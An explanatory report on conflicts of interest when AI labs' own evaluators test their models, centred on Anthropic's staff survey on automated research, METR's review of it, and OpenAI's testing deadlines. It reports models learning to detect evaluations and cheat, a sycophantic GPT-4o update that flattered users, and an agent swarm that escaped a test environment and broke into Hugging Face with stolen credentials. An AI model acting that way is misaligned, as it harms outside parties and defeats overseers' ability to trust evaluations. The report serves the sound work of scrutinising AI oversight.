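# Conflicts of interest when an AI lab's safety evaluators must also show that safety is improving

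## Safety evaluators at AI labs and their two duties

Internal evaluators are employees of an AI company who test its models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and report the results. Some of them form a red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use the results to decide whether to release a model, and they publish many of them as evidence that the model is safe enough. The people who look for faults, or their close colleagues, therefore also help argue that the company has those faults under control. Whether this second duty interferes with the first is an old question in drug trials, auditing and aircraft certification, but a fairly new one in AI.

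### Between training and release

Developers train a model on a great deal of data and find out afterwards what it can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, splits the path to release into stages. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to the outside. During internal deployment, when its staff use the model, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour. External deployment, the release to customers, requires protection against misuse at scale.

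Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help someone do great harm. In biology, testers may compare how far people get in a hazardous task with and without the model. In computer security, they have the model try to find and exploit software flaws. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, because weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and reviews companies' risk reports, lists full elicitation among the shared commitments in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

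Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives users or sabotages work, rather than what it can do. They are hard to run well. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models have started to cheat more and to learn when they are being evaluated, so testers can't be sure how the same model would act unobserved. In safeguard tests, a red team looks for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the filters and refusals meant to keep users from the model's dangerous abilities.

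Evaluators compare their findings with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards or reporting. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns the automation of AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include such automation. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined growth is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and a year at double pace would bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. No test measures the pace of progress directly, so somebody has to judge whether it has doubled.

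OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. The company does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model met this threshold, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing it at every stage.

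The public sees the outcome mainly in two documents. A system card accompanies a model and gives its test results and safety findings. A risk report is a company's argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic weighed its systems' capabilities against its existing measures to contain them.

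### Who employs the evaluators and who decides

The company under evaluation pays its internal evaluators, and its executives make the final decision. At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues comment on its weak points, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, then receive the report. Their approval is required only when the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that other developers already create.

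OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group made up of its own leaders. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, wants OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

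In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026). Whether or not the team was disbanded, evaluators work in a hierarchy that also builds and ships models. One person in that hierarchy can have a lot of responsibility. David Robinson, who has since resigned, led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader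 who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026).

These employees might benefit from a good result. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, which are worth more when products ship on time, and The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI was heading for a very large stock market listing. Promotion depends on managers who may want the launch, and a safety team that can show progress can more easily defend its budget and standing. Anthropic's policy contains no rule on how it pays or promotes evaluators, so the strength of these interests can only be inferred.

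Some findings also have more serious consequences for the company than others. GovAI, an AI governance research group, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. An evaluator who reported that a model had reached that level could in principle have stopped the company's main business. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead. Such a finding can still have consequences, because Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

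### Conflict of interest and the double duty

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as pay, career or team success, could sway a professional judgement, whether or not it does. An evaluator who receives shares in the company has a conflict from that day, though they may go on to make scrupulous judgements for years. The conflict comes from the evaluator's position, whereas misconduct is something a person does, such as inventing data or knowingly hiding a bad result. This distinction matters because results can become biased even when nobody is dishonest.

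Anthropic applies this sense of conflict of interest to outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Nor should the reviewers be a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with access close to an employee's. An internal evaluator would fail Anthropic's test on salary alone. This is not improper, since the rule is for outsiders and everyone knows who pays the staff, but it shows how far an insider is from what the company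 itself counts as disinterested.

An evaluator with a double duty must both find faults and help show that safety is good or improving, which is a more specific problem than pay. Anthropic's policy includes both duties. The company promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals on which it grades its own progress, and by April 2026 it said it had met two of them. One of its planned measures involves both duties in the work of a single team. Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for them. Each jailbreak the red team finds is progress towards that goal, but it is also evidence against the safeguards whose strength the company has to demonstrate.

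Anthropic has some safeguards. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns.

### Six points at which an incentive can reach a result

Evaluators make a series of judgement calls, and incentives can influence any of them. The examples below show where these calls arise, but none is evidence that anyone distorted a result.

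1. Choice of test. Someone decides which dangers to test for, and a danger that nobody tests for produces no bad result. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no data on its models' ability to do AI research.

2. Effort in elicitation. On the page where it logs changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) still carries its admission from October 2024 that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques. One was best-of-N, which means letting the model try N times and keeping the best attempt. The difference can be large. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate low and said that it had begun to track such gaps.

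3. Scrutiny of unwelcome results. People tend to look for the bug behind an awkward number and to accept a convenient one. This is selective follow-up: checking again only those results that point one way, so that errors in the other direction stay uncorrected. OpenAI ran more tests on Astra after the alarming result in August, and they confirmed the alarm. Whether a reassuring result would have drawn the same extra work is unknown, and a similar doubt arises over Anthropic's survey of its own staff on automated research.

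4. The decision to stop testing. Suppose a test misses a real danger one time in five, and a team reruns it until it comes out clean, up to three times. The chance of a false all-clear rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8³, about 49%. Stopping too early does damage as well. In 2024 Anthropic overran its own three-month limit by three days to improve its elicitation, and afterwards lengthened the interval to six months. Some outside testers, by contrast, told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks.

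5. Interpretation against a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The burden of proof matters here. OpenAI sounded the alarm over Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, which takes much less evidence than showing that the model had reached it. A company can also move the line, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, in order, it said, to track the threat better.

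6. What is reported. Anthropic may redact a Risk Report for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, among others, and undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists. In the February 2026 report one appendix appears in the table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". An outsider can rarely tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out.

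Evaluators can also have reasons to exaggerate danger. A team that uncovers a serious danger may gain staff, computing power and influence, and its members may gain a reputation for rigour. The company may benefit too, since a model too dangerous to release freely sounds powerful, and critics accuse the labs of exaggerating danger for that reason. OpenAI's warning about Astra also advertised what Astra could do. A team with this bias would push hard to elicit dangerous capabilities, rerun tests until something failed, and count borderline results as crossing a threshold. An observer who knows only that evaluators have a stake in the result therefore cannot tell in which direction to correct it.

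### The case for internal evaluation

Employees can test a model that outsiders have barely seen. According to Axios, outside researchers often share one connection to a model and reach its usage limit before they can finish a large evaluation. The timing of access also matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Hobbhahn's argument also supports giving outsiders earlier access, but for now the people present during training and internal tests are mostly staff.

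Staff also know how the model works and whom to call when something looks wrong. The Next Web, in an article otherwise critical of OpenAI's reorganisation, concedes that a separate risk team's warnings can pile up without anyone acting on them, and that placing the analysis next to the engineering may work better. Internal evaluators can also report quickly. OpenAI published its first warning about Astra the day after it reached its conclusion.

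A company has its own reasons to want accurate safety evaluations, since a model that escapes its sandbox is a problem for its developer first. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. Outside evaluators are less independent than they appear, because companies grant access voluntarily and, as Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side."

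Critics doubt that any of this is enough. Brundage and colleagues think third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, go further and call self-evaluation structurally incapable of ensuring safety. They say companies design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for launch, and they blame incentives and organisation rather than incompetent individuals. They argue largely by analogy with aviation, medicines and financial auditing. The Astra episode is hard to reconcile with their strong claim, although it is a single case that OpenAI chose to make public. It does not weaken the narrower view that insiders' results need a check.

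Other fields have tried four remedies that still let insiders do the evaluating. Rotation means replacing evaluators, or moving them to other work, after a fixed period. Blinding means that whoever measures or judges the result does not know facts that could sway it. Pre-registration means recording the question, method and pass mark before the test, so that others can see any later change. External verification means having people outside the company check its safety claims.

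## Anthropic's staff survey on automated research, and the outside review of it

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could do the work of its junior researchers. Its usual tests could no longer settle the question, so it asked 16 staff members. Five initially gave answers that suggested danger, and Anthropic followed up with those five but not the other eleven. METR later reviewed Anthropic's argument with access to unpublished material. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

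### Tests the model had outgrown

Anthropic's threshold at the time, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Staff also called it ASL-4, after the company's AI Safety Levels, a set of numbered tiers of safeguards. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to protect it to the ASL-3 security standard, as it already did for Opus 4.6. The company also had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

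The Takeoff Intel team tested the model, and the Alignment Stress Testing team criticised their report. Most of the tests could rule out the danger that the model could replace a researcher, but could not confirm it. A model that fails at small research tasks cannot replace a researcher, but one that succeeds may still be unable to work on vague problems for weeks without supervision, which the job also requires.

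Opus 4.6 got high scores. One task was to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code that carries out a model's calculations on a chip. Anthropic estimated in the system card that a 300-fold speed-up represents about 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and 427-fold with an experimental one. It sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, compared with 4-fold for the expert solution. On a set of scaled-down research projects it scored 0.612, when Anthropic needed a score below 0.6 to rule the threshold out. It still fell short on some tasks, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66% of the harder tests and needed 90%. But Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence for ruling the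 threshold out.

Anthropic also looked at how its staff used Opus 4.6 and found a significant number of real tasks that the model had failed but that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. But the decision rested mainly on the survey, and Anthropic called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

### Sixteen answers

The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the lowest available answer as "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the probability at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have chosen it.

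In the opening line of the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", Anthropic told staff that the survey was "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". That line allows for both outcomes, but the label on the table with the key question was less neutral, with Anthropic asking about capabilities that a junior researcher would have and "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Anthropic's previous surveys had concentrated on heavy users of its models. This time it included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, reasoning that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. But it conceded that people with little experience of a model can hardly have an informed opinion of it.

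Eleven of the 16 ticked "unlikely". Three thought the replacement likely with the improvements, and two thought it possible already. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reporting very small gains in their own productivity. Anthropic therefore contacted all five directly, which means the answers were not anonymous. It reported that each of them had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

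The system card contains both the first answers and the final count of 0 out of 16. The table in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has only the final result: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and referred readers to the system card for details.

Anthropic had not set a pass mark. It said it would broadly expect many yes answers, across most or all of its research areas, if a model had really crossed the threshold. Five out of 16 might not have counted as many, so Anthropic could perhaps have reached the same conclusion without contacting anyone. If it had pre-registered a pass mark, readers would know whether that was the case.

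That same month, Mowshowitz wondered in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary in his AI newsletter, whether the follow-up amounted to reminding people "how important it was that they not answer yes". He also thought the 50% bar was too high. He would treat the model as over the threshold at a 10% chance, because ruling something out takes more than finding it unlikely. OpenAI later applied this stricter standard to Astra. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in the survey.

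Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. According to Anthropic's system card, however, crossing the threshold would have required only the security standard and the affirmative case.

### How a one-sided check shifts the count

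An invented example shows how selective follow-up affects a survey. Suppose 4 of 16 employees think a model meets the threshold and 12 think it does not. Each person has a 0.2 probability of misreading the question and giving the opposite of their intended answer. On average, 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 of the first group and 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 of the second say yes, so the expected number of yes answers before any follow-up is 5.6.

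Someone then talks to everyone who said yes and clears up the misunderstandings. The 2.4 mistaken yes answers become no, which leaves 3.2. Nobody talks to the people who said no, so the 0.8 believers who said no by mistake are still counted as no. Talking to all 16 people would have given the true figure of 4.

In this example, the one-sided check improves the count, since 3.2 is closer to 4 than 5.6 is. But the remaining error always lowers the count of yes answers, and a bigger survey does not remove it. Each correction is accurate, so the bias comes entirely from the choice of whom to ask again.

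However, misreading alone would seldom bring the count down to zero. All four believers would have to misread the question, which has a probability of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or about one in 600. With a single believer, the probability is one in five. Anthropic's final result is therefore fair evidence that few of the 16 put the probability above one half, provided the real conversations only corrected misunderstandings. It is much weaker evidence if they also led someone to abandon a considered opinion.

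Anthropic had a sensible reason to contact the five, since several had contradicted themselves. But anyone who reported a very large productivity gain from the model while calling the replacement unlikely could also be contradicting themselves, and would have been worth contacting too. Estimates of the gain ranged from 30% to 700%.

### METR's objections

METR began its official review on March 6, 2026. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the Risk Report and some results from monitoring for faster progress. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. On April 27 it sent two finished versions, one on the Risk Report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published the review on May 8, according to *Updates*, its running list of publications.

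METR grades an issue as minor if it is very unlikely to change the key conclusion. A significant issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim but leaves the key conclusion standing, and a critical one is likely to affect that conclusion. The original version contained these objections:

| METR's objection | Grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers every probability from 0 to 50% | Significant |
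| Staff may judge AI's effect on their own work badly | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it | Significant |
| Anthropic does not argue for its assumption that automation will become risky in AI research before it does in other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
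| The survey's title and framing may sway the answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| Anthropic dropped the word "modest" when it described the improvements | Minor |

METR worried less about the follow-up than Anthropic's critics had in February. It thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. But it had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these five employees, although it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

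METR was more troubled that one of the five respondents never directly answered the question, even when Anthropic followed up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among those who did not believe that the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate. After the follow-up, 15 of the 16 respondents had put the probability below 50% and one had not answered, so the result was incomplete rather than unanimous.

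The lowest answer was a bigger problem. Even a truly unanimous survey would have told Anthropic only that everyone put the probability between 0 and 50%, which METR called "an extremely wide range". It is hard to conclude from this that the risk is very low. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it sceptical of people's own estimates. It especially doubted that staff could say how much a model they had hardly used might improve with better elicitation. On the kernel task, for example, a new scaffold more than doubled the best result.

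METR's objection about speed applied to the argument as a whole. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, no researcher would have been fully replaced. Yet progress could become much faster and bring the dangers that Anthropic feared from full automation. There was a hint of this in the survey, where the median respondent estimated a doubling of productivity even though the official result was that the model could not replace anyone.

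METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied largely on its own tests of the model and on several months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any risky field of science. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR would "likely disagree" with the conclusion. Further material that Anthropic shared privately, including examples of the model's mistakes, made METR more confident, but not enough to agree on that basis. Later evidence supported the judgement Anthropic's executives made in February, but they had made it on a weaker basis, since they could not have known how the months of public use would turn out.

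This also explains why METR graded nothing as critical. METR wrote that without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information, and it would have called some of the issues critical if the answers had not satisfied it. Even with that evidence, METR marked itself "uncertain" on whether the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to consider the risk low, which was one step of the argument.

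Most of the survey's faults (the framing, the one-sided follow-up, the missing answer and the missing word "modest") make the model look less capable or the finding look firmer. A team that hopes to rule out a danger could easily produce this pattern without meaning to. But a reviewer checking a claim that risk is low, as METR was, looks mainly for reasons it might be higher and is less likely to list mistakes that exaggerate the danger. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it seems.

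METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of what access each respondent had to the model and for how long. It suggested that Anthropic report earlier signs of acceleration, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency or in spending on AI research. None of these recommendations addresses the problem with the follow-up, which Anthropic could fix with little effort by contacting all the respondents, or a random few from each side.

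### Disclosure and the terms of the review

Outsiders know about most of this because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic published the first answers and the follow-up in the system card, where Mowshowitz and others found them, and gave METR the questions that METR later criticised. METR's updated version no longer mentions the missing answer or the missing "modest" because METR expected Anthropic to correct both.

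Anthropic had also reduced how much depended on the survey. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report, to the standard that AI R&D-4 required, for every more capable frontier model, so that compliance would not rest on a difficult and subjective judgement. It kept this promise for Opus 4.6. A yes from the survey would therefore have required the company to do little beyond what it was already doing. Announcing a yes would still have been awkward, but the staff who ran the survey had less reason to want a no than Barnett's remark about halting development suggests.

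The terms of the review favoured Anthropic. METR had signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed its text before publication. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, though METR could disclose that redactions had been made. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which both sides said was because they were still trying out the process. Anthropic redacted nothing and allowed the review to be published.

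A veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it, since the reviewer knows throughout that a harsh review may not be published. Two facts make this less of a worry here. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have asked questions if none had appeared. METR also published its finding that the Risk Report did not adequately support its own conclusion, which is the sort of finding a company would use a veto to block. METR still wanted to end general vetoes and limit publication review to redactions. The participating companies had no right of approval over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an industry-wide study of the same period.

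### METR's other reviews, and a new way of ruling out the risk

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports twice before. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Two of their colleagues wrote an internal review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dated October 28, agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment. Anthropic had shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the review. METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that a developer could game such a review if it wanted to.

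In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, again using an unredacted copy. It wrote separate reviews of the original text and a revised version, which it received on March 3, and it would do the same in May. Anthropic could therefore correct its report in response to criticism, while readers could still see what METR thought of the original.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October, using only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact it and again redacted nothing. After hearing from the company, METR changed some minor wording but not its conclusions. METR expected different terms in future because Anthropic had meanwhile announced a new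 policy on independent evaluators.

By then Anthropic had changed how it ruled out the risk from automated research. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, rested its overall conclusion on the finding that the new model did not go beyond the most capable one the company already had. This comparison settles the matter for a weaker model but leaves it open for the strongest. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, it was using a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". That closes the gap METR had pointed out in May, since research can speed up a great deal before a model can replace any one researcher.

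It also replaces a question about opinions with a difficult one about measurement. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company reported signs of acceleration in its August Risk Report. On the threshold, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

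METR's staff had much deeper access to the company by the time it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On the same day it published an estimate of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the estimate as roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and with AI itself probably responsible for most of the increase.

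The two estimates do not measure quite the same thing, because Anthropic compared its speed with what it would be without AI, and METR compared it with an earlier period. But a range of 1.3 to 3 includes the threshold of 2, so an evaluator could defend saying that the speedup was above or below it. An incentive could therefore influence the evaluator's answer as much as it could with the staff survey.

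Readers are also less able to check the reasoning than they were in May. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November publications, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

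## OpenAI's launch deadlines and the dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI employees have complained more about how little time they get for testing than about how the results are interpreted, which was the issue in the dispute over Anthropic's survey. Some said in 2024 and 2025 that launch dates were cutting into the time for safety tests, and in 2026 two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. That autumn OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. It accuses them of mishandling sensitive information, and they call this a pretext.

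### Less time to test

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, then its main model, in May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported that staff had run the tests for catastrophic risks in one week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the team responsible said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that it was not the best way to do them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Five senators led by Brian Schatz then wrote to the company, according to *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* on Whistleblowers Blog.

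In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months, and said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

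Suppose a tester needs 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, with the same chance of success each day. If the model has the ability, the tester will find it within a week with probability 1 − e^(−7/60), or about 11%, and within six months with probability 1 − e^(−180/60), or about 95%. If the tester initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 18% after a week and about 1% after six months.

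Ten people working separately for a week would find the ability about 69% of the time, so OpenAI has a point about efficiency. But automated tests mostly speed up the search for dangers somebody has already thought of. They help less with finding an ability that testers discover by chance after two months of trying things out.

Even a scrupulous tester with one week can honestly report finding nothing, and the company can publish that as evidence of safety. The only person with a conflict of interest may be the executive who set the date. A short deadline favours release if the company releases a model unless testers find a danger, but it favours caution if testers must first rule the danger out, as with Astra in August 2026.

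### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Lack of time was not the main problem with the update.

In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI disclosed that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which compare a small group of users' reactions to the new version with other users' reactions to the old one. OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy. It chose to trust the test results over the testers' impressions, and later said that this was the wrong call.

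The A/B tests could hardly have exposed this fault, because people tend to like flattery. The behaviour that worried the testers probably improved the score. A tester who can only say that something feels wrong is in a weak position to argue against a good score, particularly when the score also predicts how popular the product will be.

OpenAI said it would start treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try updates early and give feedback. These changes give testers more influence, but the company still decides whether a doubt is serious enough to stop a launch. Outsiders know about the testers' doubts only because OpenAI published them, after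 users had already noticed the fault.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a commitment

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Gallagher writes from the perspective of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks how AI companies change and breach their safety policies. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report on the model that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

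OpenAI said in its defence that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it has no robust way to evaluate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI always meant the rule this way, under its reading the safeguards would depend on evaluators making a finding that, by the company's own account, nobody can make reliably. A model could therefore go without safeguards because no good test exists. OpenAI was also interpreting its own commitment when the stricter reading would have meant more work before it could ship. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle such a dispute before the launch.

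Anthropic has felt the same pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its original scaling policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

### The warnings about monitoring

Emails described in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) are the most direct evidence that release dates influenced testing at OpenAI. Two employees wrote to top executives that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The two employees said the company added no further security measures.

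In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI later let the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack.

Such warnings may look better in hindsight than they did at the time, because large companies receive many warnings and reporters look for the ones that came true. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces internal complaints about the company's security practices back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, so executives had probably heard similar concerns often. But their answer is revealing whatever happened later. As the Times describes the emails, executives defended the pace of testing by citing the release date, and the Times does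 not report them arguing that the monitoring was good enough.

Some evidence also suggests that better monitoring would have helped. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on a replay of the events. The test favored the monitors, since OpenAI built or improved them knowing what had gone wrong, but it does suggest that the two employees had asked for something feasible.

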